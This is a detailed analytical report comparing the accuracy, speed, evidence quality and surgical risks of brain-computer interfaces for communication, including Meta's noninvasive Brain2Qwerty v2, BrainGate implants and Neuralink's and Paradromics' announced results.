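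This was a harder test than copying sentences, especially on the phone, where her grandchildren had to understand her from the synthetic voice alone. Harrell had already conversed freely for nearly two years, but with cables attached to his head. The advance is speaking freely with this fully implanted device, only about three months after surgery.

The announcement's evidence on accuracy is two sentences, one of 7 words and one of 20, that Paradromics reports as free of errors. They show that the system can work very well, but they can't be converted into a WER, because she produced other sentences in the session and the company chose which ones to quote. If she had attempted only these two, they would be fairly strong evidence, since a decoder with a WER of 10% and random errors would get all 27 words right only about 6% of the time. But the same decoder would get about half of all 7-word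 sentences and one in eight 20-word sentences completely right, so a long session would provide several perfect examples.

Paradromics also found distinct patterns of activity for attempted and imagined speech in the same participant. Telling the two apart could help a decoder ignore words that the user is only thinking. It might eventually let people communicate without the effort of trying to move their mouths, but that would require decoding imagined sentences, which is much harder than recognising that someone is imagining speech.

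The demonstration was part of Connect-One, an early feasibility study at three US sites. Two of its investigators have published detailed results from implants. David Brandman of UC Davis, the lead investigator, helped lead Harrell's study, and Daniel Rubin, who runs one of the other sites, is a senior author of the typing study.

### How much weight an announcement can bear

A video or a quoted sentence is good evidence that what it shows happened at least once. Neuralink and Paradromics work with hospitals, named doctors and patients who can speak to journalists, so inventing a demonstration would be risky. These demonstrations are weaker evidence of how often the system works, and for whom, because the company chooses which participant, week and measure to present.

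Reporting only the best session can make a system look considerably better than it usually is, even when every number is correct. Suppose a participant completes six test sessions with an average WER of 10% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The best session will typically have a WER of about 6%.

Published studies can have the same bias, and T18's 22 wpm is also a top speed. But readers of those studies can see more of the surrounding data. Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again* (2024), for instance, gives the number of sessions and hours behind Harrell's first results. The table shows them alongside the VOICE announcement.

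| | Harrell, published in 2024 | VOICE participant, announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 84 sessions over 32 weeks | first week |
| Word accuracy with 125,000 words | 90.2% at first, later 97.5% | 94.2% |
| Speed | about 32 wpm | 75 wpm |
| Free conversation | over 248 hours | not disclosed |

Universities also exaggerate in press releases, as UC Davis Health did about Harrell's accuracy and speed, but readers could check those claims against the published study. Nobody outside Neuralink can yet check the 75 wpm figure this way.

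A conference talk gets more scrutiny than an announcement but less than a paper, because other specialists can ask questions but usually see only a summary of the data. Neuralink's entry for its presentation describes it as early data shared at the meeting, though it is listed under the journal *Muscle & Nerve*, which could make it look like a full article. On 1 December 2026, The Drey Dossier, a newsletter critical of the company, wrote that Neuralink had still not produced the peer-reviewed paper on its human trials that it had promised in October 2025.

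In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to start LINK, a pivotal trial, which is the stage meant to supply the main evidence for approving a product. LINK is about controlling digital devices. Silverman stresses that the implant remains investigational and that the company did not announce the trial's size or length. The FDA's permission means that it found the trial plan acceptable, but doesn't confirm the VOICE figures.

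VOICE should produce a more complete record even if Neuralink never publishes a paper. FDAAA TrialsTracker, which monitors whether sponsors meet US reporting rules, lists October 2028 as the trial's completion date and 31 October 2029 as the deadline for its results.

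## Accuracy and speed on equal terms

The table lists the main results for each system. Most of the speech figures come from the survey by Yang and colleagues, which is more exact than the press reports. Every error rate comes from a copy task, except possibly Neuralink's. The company has not disclosed what its participant did. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| System and participants | Task | WER | Speed (wpm) | Vocabulary | Calibration | Live? | Status |
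|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain2Qwerty v2, nine healthy volunteers | typing on a real keyboard | 39% average, 22% best | – | no fixed list | 10 hours each | no | preprint, 2026 |
| Typing implant, T18 (spinal cord injury) | attempted finger movements | 1.6% | 22 at best | general English | 30 sentences can be enough | yes | journal, 2026 |
| Typing implant, T17 (ALS) | attempted finger movements | – | 9 | general English | 30 sentences can be enough | yes | journal, 2026 |
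| Stanford speech implant, Pat Bennett (ALS) | attempted speech | 23.8% | 62 | 125,000 words | 41 minutes of recording a day | yes | journal, 2023 |
| UCSF speech implant, one woman (stroke) | attempted speech | 25.5% | 78 | 1,024 words | – | yes | journal, 2023 |
| UC Davis speech implant, Casey Harrell (ALS), aloud | attempted speech | 2.5% | 32 | 125,000 words | 1.9 hours to reach 9.8%, more to reach 2.5% | yes | journal, 2024 |
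| The same implant, Harrell speaking silently | attempted speech | 3.5% | 50 | 125,000 words | automatic updates during use | yes | journal, 2026 |
| Neuralink speech, one VOICE participant | not disclosed | 5.8% | 75 | 125,000 words | less than a week | apparently | announced, 2026 |
| Neuralink typing, participants with ALS | imagined finger movements | – | 40 | – | – | apparently | announced, 2026 |
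| Paradromics, one woman (motor neuron disease) | free conversation | – | – | – | – | yes | announced, 2026 |

v2's best volunteer had a slightly lower WER than the two speech implants of 2023. This is the best support for Zhang and colleagues' statement that their accuracy is starting to reach a level "previously thought exclusive to surgical implants". But it compares the best of nine healthy typists with two people who had lost their speech and who produced text live at 62 and 78 wpm. The average volunteer's WER was 39%, much higher than with either implant, and later implants make far fewer errors.

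Implants don't always score well either. Yang and colleagues list several results that are no better than v2's:

- A locked-in person on a ventilator, who had long been unable to articulate speech, had a live WER of 22% with a vocabulary of only 50 words. With an unrestricted vocabulary, the best block of sentences had a WER of 48%. Stored recordings from day 68 gave 39%, the same as v2's average.
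- Two people who imagined speaking, without trying to move, had WERs of 26% and 54% with 125,000 words.
- Listeners who wrote down the words from a direct brain-to-voice system got a median of 43.75% wrong.

These were all harder tests than typing on a keyboard with healthy hands, and nobody has tested v2 under comparable conditions. The first participant had far more severe paralysis than T18, the second task involved no attempted movement, and the voice system had to produce each sound before a language model could use the rest of the sentence.

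When listeners to the voice system only had to pick the right sentence from six options, they succeeded 94.34% of the time. An article could accurately describe the same speech as 94% or 56% intelligible, but only the 56% figure is roughly comparable to v2's word accuracy of 61%.

### Typing against typing

The fairest comparison for v2 is the BrainGate typing implant, because both systems decode finger movements and both were tested on English sentences supplied by the researchers. The average v2 volunteer had a WER of 39%, 24 times the 1.6% that T18 had with the implant. The best v2 volunteer had a WER of 22%, 14 times T18's. In a 100-word email, that would mean 39 wrong words for the average v2 volunteer, 22 for the best, and one or two for T18.

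The two studies differ in several ways that affect this result.

Meta's volunteers were healthy and pressed real keys, which favours v2. Their brains produced complete movements and registered the feel of each key, whereas T18 could only attempt to move. The size of this advantage is unknown because nobody has published a test of v2 with people who only attempt to type. The results from the locked-in speech participant suggest the advantage could be large.

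Comparing an average of nine people with the better of two favours the implant. The abstract by Jude and colleagues omits T17's error rate, so the two men's average can't be calculated, but T17 would need a WER of about 76% for their average to reach v2's 39%. That is very unlikely for a man who used the system to write over a hundred sentences of his own. Comparing v2's best volunteer with T18 instead slightly favours v2, because the best of nine people tends to be further above average than the better of two (about 1.5 standard deviations against 0.6, if ability follows a bell curve).

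Brain2Qwerty v2 has the advantage of more training data. Its volunteers each typed about 2,400 sentences, some 80 times the 30 that can be enough to calibrate the implant. The real difference is smaller, because 30 is a minimum and T18 recorded more. But each volunteer's decoder also learned from 80 hours of recordings of the other eight volunteers.

The language model also gives v2 an advantage, because Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned for this task, is far more capable than T18's 5-gram model. Without language models, the gap looks much smaller. v2's encoder gets 28% of characters wrong and T18's network gets 10.2% wrong, a ratio of less than three to one, compared with 24 to one for word errors in the final text.

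The ratio grows because a language model can easily correct a word with one wrong letter but is less reliable when several are wrong. If errors fall at random, 8% of T18's five-letter words would have two or more wrong letters before correction, compared with 43% of v2's. A moderate difference in signal quality therefore becomes a very large difference in readable text, and a moderate improvement in v2's encoder could produce a larger improvement in its sentences.

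Two other results suggest that the language models aren't the main reason for the gap. With a simple n-gram model in place of Qwen3, v2 has a WER of 43%, so it still makes far more errors than T18. Yang and colleagues also describe a competition in which research groups decoded the same implant recordings of attempted speech. The WER was 9.76% with the standard software and 5.10% with the best entry, so better software nearly halved the errors, a much smaller change than the 24-fold difference.

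Brain2Qwerty v2's scores come from stored recordings and T18's from live use, a difference that could favour either system. Live use brings delays and distractions, but it lets the user respond to the output. T18 became almost three times as fast over two months while his decoder's design stayed the same. Meta's volunteers could not learn in this way because they saw no output.

Most of these differences favour v2, so matching the studies more closely would probably widen the gap. The main uncertainty on the other side is how typical T18 is.

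### From word errors to correct sentences

Word error rates can be hard to relate to everyday use, because people usually need a whole sentence to be right. The simplest estimate assumes that each word has the same chance of being wrong, whatever happens to the others. The probability that a sentence of *n* words contains no errors is then

P = (1 − WER)ⁿ.

The last column of the table gives the average number of attempts a user would need to get one perfect sentence, which is 1/P.

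| Result | WER | Seven-word sentences with no errors | Attempts per perfect sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2, average volunteer | 39% | 3% | 32 |
| v2, best volunteer | 22% | 18% | 5.7 |
| VOICE participant | 5.8% | 66% | 1.5 |
| Harrell, silent copying | 3.5% | 78% | 1.3 |
| T18, typing | 1.6% | 89% | 1.1 |

The gap widens with longer sentences. At 10.7 words, the average length of Harrell's sentences at home, a word error rate of 39% leaves 0.5% of sentences without errors, while a rate of 1.6% leaves 84%.

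Researchers can also count perfect sentences directly. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* reports this as the sentence match rate, alongside WER. For v2, The Decoder gives the rate only for the best volunteer, who reached 28%, well above the estimate of 18%.

The volunteer had many perfect sentences and many with several errors, but relatively few with exactly one, so the errors must cluster. Of the volunteer's sentences, 28% had no errors and 47% had at most one, so 19% had exactly one. If errors were independent at a WER of 22%, 41% of five-word sentences and 35% of seven-word sentences would have exactly one. Short sentences could explain the share of perfect sentences without clustering, since a five-word sentence would have a 29% chance of being perfect.

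When errors cluster in some sentences, more sentences are perfect at the same WER. Suppose half of a person's sentences have a WER of 10% and the other half 34%. The average is still 22%, but 27% of seven-word sentences would be perfect instead of 18%, because nearly all the perfect ones come from the easier half.

Errors cluster partly because the signal may be worse during some sentences, for example if the volunteer moves or loses concentration. The language model also contributes because it chooses words that fit together. When most of a sentence is right, the context helps it with the rest, but an early wrong guess can lead it to choose other words that fit the mistake. That is probably how "cars are not allowed on this road" became a fluent sentence about falling down the stairs.

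Some words are also harder to decode than others. *The Hidden Limitations of CTC in SOTA Brain-to-Text BCI Systems* reports that words with less than a 10% probability in their sentence have three times the error rate of frequent words. If one word in five were this improbable, an overall WER of 5.8% would mean about 4% for the other words and 12% for the improbable ones. A sentence with several names or technical terms would be much more likely to contain errors than small talk, and listeners are often least able to guess those words.

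Clustering should also raise the average v2 volunteer's share of perfect sentences above the estimated 3%. That share is unlikely to reach the best volunteer's 28%, so most sentences would still need correction.

The number of attempts in the table is also rough. Repeating a sentence helps if random noise caused the error, but less if the sentence contains a word the decoder always gets wrong. The user also has to see the result before deciding whether to try again, so the system must work live or at least show each sentence soon after the user finishes it.

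### Does Brain2Qwerty v2 run live?

Sources disagree on whether v2 decodes in real time. Meta describes it as "capable of real-time sentence decoding", and the study's abstract says it works from "real-time" MEG recordings. Road to VR's *Meta’s Brain AI Takes a Step Closer to Telepathy* also lists real-time decoding among the improvements over the first version. But The Decoder says real-time capability is still missing, and The Next Web says the models produce nothing until a full typing session has finished.

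The Next Web is less reliable on this point because it mixes up the two versions' keystroke times, so its remark about real time could also describe the older system. The Decoder distinguishes between the versions and still reports that v2 does not work in real time.

Nobody has shown v2 decoding live. The volunteers in the experiment typed without seeing any text, so they could not have used the decoder's output even if the software had produced it immediately.

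Meta may mean something more limited, such as software that could process a recording quickly enough. Dropping the keystroke times removes one obstacle, which Lévy and colleagues had named as a limitation of the first version, but producing text during typing takes several further steps.

The first is to choose characters before the sentence is complete. An encoder that attends to the whole recording can use the signal from the end of a sentence to interpret the beginning. Engineers can restrict attention to the past and a brief look ahead, but the encoder then has less information, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The network in T18's implant already works within such limits.

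Qwen3 would also need changes, because it corrects a complete line of characters. It could repeatedly revise a partial sentence, but then words might change after the user had read them.

The system must also recognise when the user is trying to write. In Meta's experiment, the researchers knew which part of each recording contained the typing, but a person using the system freely would also rest, listen and think. Even Harrell's implant occasionally detected speech and produced nonsense when he was supposed to be asleep, according to Yang and colleagues.

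A simpler possibility is to decode each sentence after the user finishes it. Harrell's synthetic voice works this way, and a short wait would not matter much for emails or messages. This may be what Meta means by "real-time sentence decoding". The system would still need a way to mark the end of each sentence, and the delay would need to be measured and published.

Yang and colleagues distinguish between offline, pseudo-online and live tests. In a pseudo-online test, the software typically receives a stored recording piece by piece, as if it were arriving at that moment. Researchers could run v2 this way on existing recordings to measure how long it takes and how much accuracy it loses without the later signal. They would still need a live test to learn how people respond to the output.

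Because v2 has not run live, it has no communication speed to compare with the implants. Each sentence in the recordings took about 15 seconds on average, which includes listening to the sentence and pausing but leaves out the time the software needs. The average also depends on how fast healthy people type. Seven words in 15 seconds would be 28 wpm, faster than T18, but that rate would reflect how efficiently the team collected data rather than how quickly a patient could communicate.

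### Correct words per minute

Speed and accuracy trade off against each other, so it helps to combine them. A simple measure is

correct words per minute = speed × (1 − WER).

Multiplying median speed by median accuracy only approximates the median number of correct words per minute, because the product of two medians is not generally the median of the products. For the 2021 speech decoder with a 50-word vocabulary, Yang and colleagues list a median speed of 15.2 words per minute and a median word error rate of 25.6%, which gives 11.3 correct words per minute. The decoder's researchers reported a median of 12.5.

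The table applies the formula to the implants with both accuracy and speed figures. Its last column gives the number of perfect seven-word sentences per minute, assuming errors are independent. The handwriting result uses T5's live output, before the language model corrected it.

| System | Speed (wpm) | WER | Correct words per minute | Perfect sentences per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, T5 | 18 | 25.1% | 13 | 0.3 |
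| Typing, T18 | 22 | 1.6% | 22 | 2.8 |
| Speech, Stanford | 62 | 23.8% | 47 | 1.3 |
| Speech, UCSF | 78 | 25.5% | 58 | 1.4 |
| Speech, Harrell aloud | 32 | 2.5% | 31 | 3.8 |
| Speech, Harrell silent | 50 | 3.5% | 48 | 5.6 |
| Speech, VOICE participant | 75 | 5.8% | 71 | 7.1 |

The systems rank differently on the two measures. The UCSF implant produces almost twice as many correct words per minute as Harrell's did when he spoke aloud, but less than half as many perfect sentences. T18's typing is slower than all the speech implants but produces about twice as many perfect sentences as the two from 2023.

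Correct words per minute overrates a fast system with many errors, because it counts correct words even in sentences that nobody can understand. The number of perfect sentences penalises small mistakes too heavily, because readers can often cope with them. It also exaggerates the differences here, since clustered errors would leave the less accurate systems with more perfect sentences than the formula predicts. A reasonable judgement is somewhere between the two. The VOICE result is the best on both measures, but it is based on a company announcement.

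Neither measure accounts for vocabulary. The UCSF participant had 1,024 words to choose from, compared with 125,000 for Harrell and Bennett. A small vocabulary makes decoding easier (Bennett's system had a WER of only 9.1% with 50 words), but it prevents the user from saying most names and many ordinary words. Yang and colleagues describe a newer measure, open-vocabulary mutual information, which also accounts for how much of everyday language the vocabulary covers. It could eventually allow fairer comparisons between systems, though it still depends on assumptions about what the user needs to say.

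Typing and speech may also have different strengths. Edward Chang told Scientific American that motor cortex signals are easier to decode, whereas those in speech-related areas might be faster and more direct. He considers it an open question which approach is better overall. The results so far fit his description, as T18 has the lowest error rate in the table and the speech implants have the highest speeds. However, Harrell now comes close to T18's accuracy at more than twice the speed.

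All of these systems are slower than ordinary conversation. The review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* puts speech at 90 to 170 wpm. Harrell's 56 wpm in free use is 33% to 62% of that rate, the VOICE participant's 75 wpm is 44% to 83%, and T18's 22 wpm is 13% to 24%.

A smartphone is a more suitable comparison for typing. The same review gives 115 characters per minute for healthy people, so T18's best of 110 would be 96% of normal. Nature Asia's figure of 81% implies a faster normal speed of about 136 characters per minute. Comparing characters rather than words avoids a discrepancy in the review, which converts its 115 characters into 12 to 19 words, although the usual five characters per word would give 23.

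People with severe paralysis often have another option, an eye-tracking keyboard. The available estimates of its speed are weak and vary. Live in the Future, a blog, gives 5 to 10 wpm without a source, while ScienceBlog estimated perhaps a few words per minute. If eye-tracking users type at 5 to 10 wpm, T18 typed two to four times as fast, and Harrell's speech is about six to eleven times as fast. T17's 9 wpm would be within the eye-tracking range, so the typing implant might offer him little extra speed, although it could still be more comfortable or more private.

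These speeds also leave out part of the time it takes to deliver a message. In the 2024 version of Harrell's system, according to Yang and colleagues, the software completed a sentence after six seconds of silence unless he pressed an on-screen button with his eyes. At 32 wpm, a seven-word sentence takes about 13 seconds to say. The six-second wait raises that to 19 seconds and lowers the effective speed to about 22 wpm. Correcting a mistake takes even more time, so for a short reply, a small improvement in accuracy can save more time than a large increase in speed.

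## Medical risk and what each system asks of the user

People who choose an implant accept the risks of brain surgery and of living with hardware in their head. Brain2Qwerty v2 avoids both, but users must sit still in a scanner for hours, which some paralysed people cannot manage.

### What surgeons do and what can go wrong

For a BrainGate implant, the surgeon opens the skull, places an electrode array on the cortex and drives the electrodes into the tissue with an air-powered tool. A bundle of gold wires connects the array to a pedestal, a socket screwed to the skull that protrudes through the scalp.

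Vance writes in *The Merge* that the surgeon removes a circular piece of skull so that Neuralink's robot can reach the brain to place the implant. The company's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, went home the day after his surgery.

In MDLinx's *New neuro tech lets patients type, talk, and game with only their*, the neurosurgeon Julie Pilitsis ranks blood vessel damage, which can cause bleeding or a stroke, as the main danger of implant surgery. She considers seizures less severe and expects them mostly right after surgery. Infection can mean a long hospital stay, and surgeons may have to remove the implant if the infection reaches it. Any repair or removal inside the skull exposes the patient to surgical risks again.

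### The BrainGate safety record

The most detailed evidence comes from Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues (2023), in *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface*. They followed 14 people who received implants between 2004 and 2021, for an average of 872 days each and 12,203 days (33.4 years) in total.

The study recorded 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious, or about two events per person per year and one serious event for every 5.6 years of implant use. None led to death, permanent additional disability or removal of the implant, and nobody had an infection inside the skull.

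These figures count every event, including repeat events in the same person. The median participant had two device-related events and one participant had 17, so the total does not measure a new patient's chance of having an event.

About half of the events (35) were skin problems around the incision or the pedestal. Carers caused many of them by cleaning the area too vigorously. One participant needed antibiotic tablets for a local skin infection.

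The more worrying complications were seizures, which two men with earlier brain injuries had four days after surgery. One of them had also bled slightly (about 2 ml) around an array during the operation. One man had received no preventive medication, and the other had missed two doses. Neither had another seizure, and the trial now gives every participant a week of preventive medication.

A third man developed prolonged seizures more than 18 months after surgery, and doctors had to suppress them with anaesthetics. The doctors never established the cause. The seizures began in the temporal lobe, away from the electrodes, which makes the implant a less likely cause but does not rule it out. He returned to the research sessions about four months later.

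*Advancing stroke rehabilitation*, a 2026 review, concludes from this study that no evidence links epileptic activity to the devices. That conclusion is defensible for the third man, but the other two had seizures so soon after surgery that the operation probably contributed.

Preparing for surgery can also cause harm. One participant with a history of blood clots in the lungs had to stop his anticoagulant for the operation. He developed another clot three days afterwards and recovered once he resumed the drug.

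A group of 14 is too small to rule out rare complications. If each person has a probability *p* of a complication, the chance that none of *n* people has it is

P = (1 − p)ⁿ.

None of the 14 people had an infection inside the skull, which is compatible with a true risk of up to about 19% per person. At that risk, a group of 14 would still have a 5% chance of no infections. The real risk is probably much lower.

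Deep brain stimulation (DBS), an established treatment for tremor, provides a larger comparison group. Rubin and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,714 DBS patients, which found infection in 3.4%, haemorrhage in 2.4% and seizures in 2.3%. These rates are only a rough guide because DBS electrodes go much deeper into the brain. With a haemorrhage risk of 2.4%, 71% of groups of 14 patients would have no haemorrhages. The BrainGate record is therefore compatible with the researchers' view that the two kinds of implant are similarly safe, but it can't establish that they are.

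The study also predates the implants with the best results. Its participants had one or two arrays, whereas Casey Harrell has four and the two men in the typing study have six each. More arrays mean more punctures in the brain. The paper on Harrell's home use, *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor*, does not report the trial's primary outcomes, which concern safety. As late as October 2026, *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, a review by Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), still relied on the totals up to 2021.

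### Sockets, surface electrodes and stents

A fully implanted device leaves no permanent opening in the skin, so it should prevent most of the irritation that BrainGate participants had. It also has no external pedestal that can get knocked. Carers once pushed a participant's pedestal against a bed headrest, and the recording quality dropped. Much of the quality returned within a month, but the signal varied more from day to day than before.

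But a fully implanted device is harder to repair. When connections failed inside another participant's pedestal, the BrainGate team restored some with conductive glue, without surgery. A dead battery under the skin would require an operation. According to MDLinx, before the FDA allowed Neuralink's first human trial, it had concerns about the lithium battery, whether the wires might migrate and whether the device could be removed safely.

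Electrodes on the surface of the brain don't pierce it, but the surgeon still has to open the skull. *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* gives a 1–3% risk of infection for electrodes under the dura (the membrane around the brain) and a 0–4% risk of bleeding that causes symptoms. Fewer than 1% of patients have permanent neurological damage. Much of the experience with these electrodes comes from short-term monitoring of people with epilepsy, so it provides little evidence about wearing them for years. Xing and colleagues describe the long-term risks of surface electrodes as different from those of penetrating electrodes, but not necessarily lower.

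The Stentrode, a mesh tube with 16 electrodes, can be implanted without opening the skull. Doctors guide it through a vein in the neck to a large vein beside the motor cortex. Xing and colleagues summarise the SWITCH trial, in which four people received one. After 12 months, none had a blocked vein or a clot at the device, and the devices had moved by less than half a millimetre on average. The eight side effects were all mild, and half were bruises. The participants had to take drugs that reduce clotting throughout the year, and nobody knows whether doctors could safely remove the device after the vein wall has grown over it.

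The lower surgical risk comes with a much weaker signal. *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* reports that attempted movement remained distinguishable from rest in five users' recordings over a year. That distinction is enough for a simple switch, but the typing implant has to tell 30 finger movements apart.

### Thread retraction in Neuralink's first participant

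In his first research session, Arbaugh controlled a cursor at 4.6 bits per second, a record for a brain-computer interface at the time. Over the following weeks, some of the implant's threads slipped out of his brain. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) shows his daily best score rising to about 8 bits per second, falling to about 2 and then gradually returning to about 8.

The company mentioned the problem in a single paragraph and didn't say how many threads had moved. Arbaugh said 85% had, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. If the other 15% stayed in place, about 150 of his 1,024 electrodes were still where the surgeons had put them. He asked whether the company could remove, fix or replace the implant, and its medical team said it would rather avoid another brain operation.

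Neuralink recovered the lost performance through software. Its engineers made the recording algorithm more sensitive to the combined activity of many neurons, and improved the decoder and the user interface. The change to the recording algorithm presumably helped because an electrode that has moved too far away to detect a single neuron's spikes can still pick up the combined activity.

The cursor-control score recovered, although the threads did not go back into the brain. Moving a cursor takes only a few independent signals, whereas decoding speech means distinguishing 39 phonemes. The same loss of electrodes could therefore do much more lasting damage to a speech implant's performance.

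Air trapped in the skull after the operation was a suspected cause of the retraction, according to Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’*. For later operations, Neuralink planned to reduce the brain's movement during surgery and shape the skull so that the implant sits closer to the brain. Matthew MacDougall, the company's head of neurosurgery, said a narrower gap would take some tension off the threads, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Musk's Neuralink says tiny wires of brain chip in first patient now*.

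Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* on the second participant, Alex, reported no thread retraction a month after his surgery. But Elon Musk estimated that only about 400 of Alex's electrodes were providing signals, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Electrodes can evidently fail to provide signals for reasons other than retraction.

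Neuralink first operated through the uncut dura in Toronto in May 2026, according to Road to VR's *Elon Musk’s Brain-chip Startup Aims for Scalability with New Transdural Procedure*. The participant controlled a cursor within an hour of the procedure, according to Wexler in *Neuralink tests brain implant approach that leaves protective layer intact*. Neuralink expects the method to be safer. Leaving the dura uncut should let in less air and leak less fluid, but it makes the blood vessels underneath harder to see. One successful operation can't show whether the method makes bleeding more or less common.

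In January 2026, Neuralink said it had recorded no serious device-related adverse events (Santhosh, 2026, *Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has 21 participants enrolled in trials*). This is encouraging, but the statement leaves out milder events and the total time that people had lived with the implant. Nine of the 21 participants had joined since September 2025. If the whole group had accumulated ten years of use, at BrainGate's rate we would expect 1.8 serious events, with about a 17% chance of none.

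The word "serious" also leaves room for judgement. *Overcoming failure*, a 2025 review of neural implants, describes the distinction between serious and other adverse events as often unclear and inconsistently reported. Arbaugh's retracted threads evidently did not count as serious, although he temporarily lost most of his cursor speed. BrainGate, by contrast, included serious events that were only possibly related to the device or the surgery.

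The table applies the earlier formula to three events that no trial participant had. The last column shows the highest risk per person, over the period observed, that would still give at least a 5% chance of seeing no cases.

| Implant | People | Event that nobody had | Highest compatible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate | 14 | infection inside the skull | 19% |
| Neuralink, by its own account | 21 | any serious device-related event | 13% |
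| Stentrode in SWITCH | 4 | blocked vein within a year | 53% |

### How long an implant lasts and what happens afterwards

Electrodes in the cortex can work for more than seven years, as Hahn found, but they wear. Xing and colleagues describe an examination of 980 electrodes removed from three people after 2.6 to 5.8 years. The coatings, insulation and tips had all changed. A standard electrical test reflected the damage fairly well for one type of electrode but not consistently across materials and arrays, so doctors can't rely on it to detect damage while the electrodes are still in the brain.

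Paradromics calls the working life of the Utah array, which BrainGate uses, "highly variable" and presents its own electrodes as more durable. The company competes with the array's maker, and its long-term evidence is four years of recordings from two sheep, with a gap of about 200 days.

The hardware can also outlast the user's ability to control it, as happened to the woman in the Netherlands with surface electrodes. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* reports that her brain signals distinguished attempted hand movement from rest for five years, then became less reliable, and by the start of the eighth year hardly did so at all. The electrodes themselves still worked, because until she stopped using the system at home, they picked up a clear response when someone brushed her hand.

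A trial can also end while the implant still works. Of the 14 BrainGate participants, six died of their underlying disease while enrolled, two were still taking part at the end of 2021, and six had hardware removed when they left, so they could not keep using the system. Five of these six had the arrays taken out. The sixth had only the pedestal removed, but the array's signals can't be read without it.

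Three of the five array removals had no complications. In another, a piece of tissue about 5 mm across, including some cortex, came out with the array, though the woman returned to her usual activities the next day. In the fifth, the dura had stuck so firmly to the brain that the surgeon judged it unsafe to search for the ends of two thin wires, and a short piece may have stayed behind. A 2026 review, *Multifunctional material platforms for neural interfaces*, warns that scarring around an implant can cause torn tissue or bleeding during removal, and that the field has no agreed removal procedure.

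Losing a working implant can be a serious harm in itself, especially for someone who relies on it as much as Harrell or the Dutch woman did. Xing and colleagues therefore treat an interruption as a safety problem when the user has no effective alternative. They recommend documenting a fallback before surgery and cite research that supports discussing technical support, removal and costs in advance. Even someone with an excellent implant should keep practising with a letter board or eye tracker.

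### What MEG asks of a person

MEG sensors only record and send no electric current, X-rays or strong magnetic field into the head, so even ten hours of scanning has no known harmful effect on the brain. *Cross-Subject Generalization in Decoding Perceived Speech from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) cites greater safety as an advantage of MEG and EEG over implants. The usual discomforts are a stiff neck, tiredness and, for some people, claustrophobia in the shielded room.

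In MEG, metal mainly disrupts the recording, whereas in MRI the magnet can pull on it or heat it. Pacemakers, nerve stimulators and some dental work produce magnetic interference far stronger than the brain's signals, especially when they move with the breath or heartbeat, so laboratories often exclude people who have them. A brain implant would probably cause the same interference, so a person who gets one may be unable to use MEG afterwards, while trying MEG first does not rule out a later implant.

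The participant also has to keep still. In a conventional scanner, the sensors are fixed but the head can move inside the helmet, and a shift of a few millimetres changes what each sensor picks up. Software can correct small movements, but not constant coughing or muscle spasms.

These limits exclude many of the people who most need help to communicate. T17 depends on a ventilator, whose motor and metal parts would cause interference close to his head. A person with advanced ALS may also need a carer to clear their airway at short notice, and may be unable to call for help from inside the room. Meta did not test whether a severely paralysed person could sit through the recordings.

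Healthy people can spread ten hours of recording over several days, but someone who tires after half an hour could need weeks. Training a decoder on other people and then adapting it to the newcomer might shorten the process. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that this improved the decoding of speech that people were listening to, but they still used the newcomer's own recordings, and a decoder for typing may not transfer as well between people.

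Implant trials also take up a lot of participants' time. Researchers visited Harrell two to four times a week until his carers took over, according to NIH. Arbaugh spent up to eight hours on research each weekday, and in one week he used his implant for 35 hours of structured sessions and 34 hours of personal use. But during many of those hours, the implant participants could already use their devices to talk to family or play chess, for example.

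### Weighing the risks

An operation makes sense if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm. In a simple model, that means

q × B × T > p × H,

where *q* is the chance that the implant works, *B* is the benefit per year compared with the person's best alternative, *T* is the number of years of use, *p* is the chance of serious lasting harm, and *H* is the size of that harm. Dividing the left side by *H* gives the highest risk worth taking. The table uses invented values, with benefit and harm measured in years of good health.

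| | Person with advanced ALS | Healthy consumer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the implant works | 75% | 75% |
| Benefit per year | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Years of use | 4 | 10 |
| Size of a serious lasting harm | 2 | 10 |
| Highest risk worth taking | 30% | 0.75% |

The 2.4% haemorrhage rate from deep brain stimulation is far below the first limit and about three times the second. Not every haemorrhage causes lasting harm, so the relevant risk would be smaller. The healthy person gains little because they can already speak and type, and they have decades of good health to lose.

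The model's value for the remaining life of someone with ALS may be too low, since a stroke that took away their last eye movements might be as bad as losing all four years. Doubling the harm to 4 still leaves a limit of 15%.

The result depends much more on the alternative. If an eye tracker already works well, the benefit of an implant might be only 0.02 a year, and the limit falls to 3%. Rubin and colleagues cite limited data in which people with ALS typed 10 to 20 characters per minute by eye gaze, or 2 to 4 wpm. In one small comparison, participants communicated faster with a manual letter board. Eye control can also fade as the disease progresses, so the same person might reasonably refuse surgery one year and want it the next.

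A healthy user would also need replacement implants. If each implant lasted seven years, 40 years of use would take six operations. With a 2.4% risk of haemorrhage per operation, the chance of at least one haemorrhage would be about 14%.

How to weigh these risks and benefits depends on the patient's own values. Arbaugh told Vance that he worried only about how much it would hurt his mother if the operation went wrong, and he liked the idea of advancing a technology that could help other people. The family of the BrainGate participant with prolonged seizures believed that he would be sad to lose his place in the research. His doctors advised against removing the array on medical grounds, and he kept it. But people who volunteer for experimental brain surgery may be unusually willing to take risks, so their choices are a poor guide to what most patients would want.

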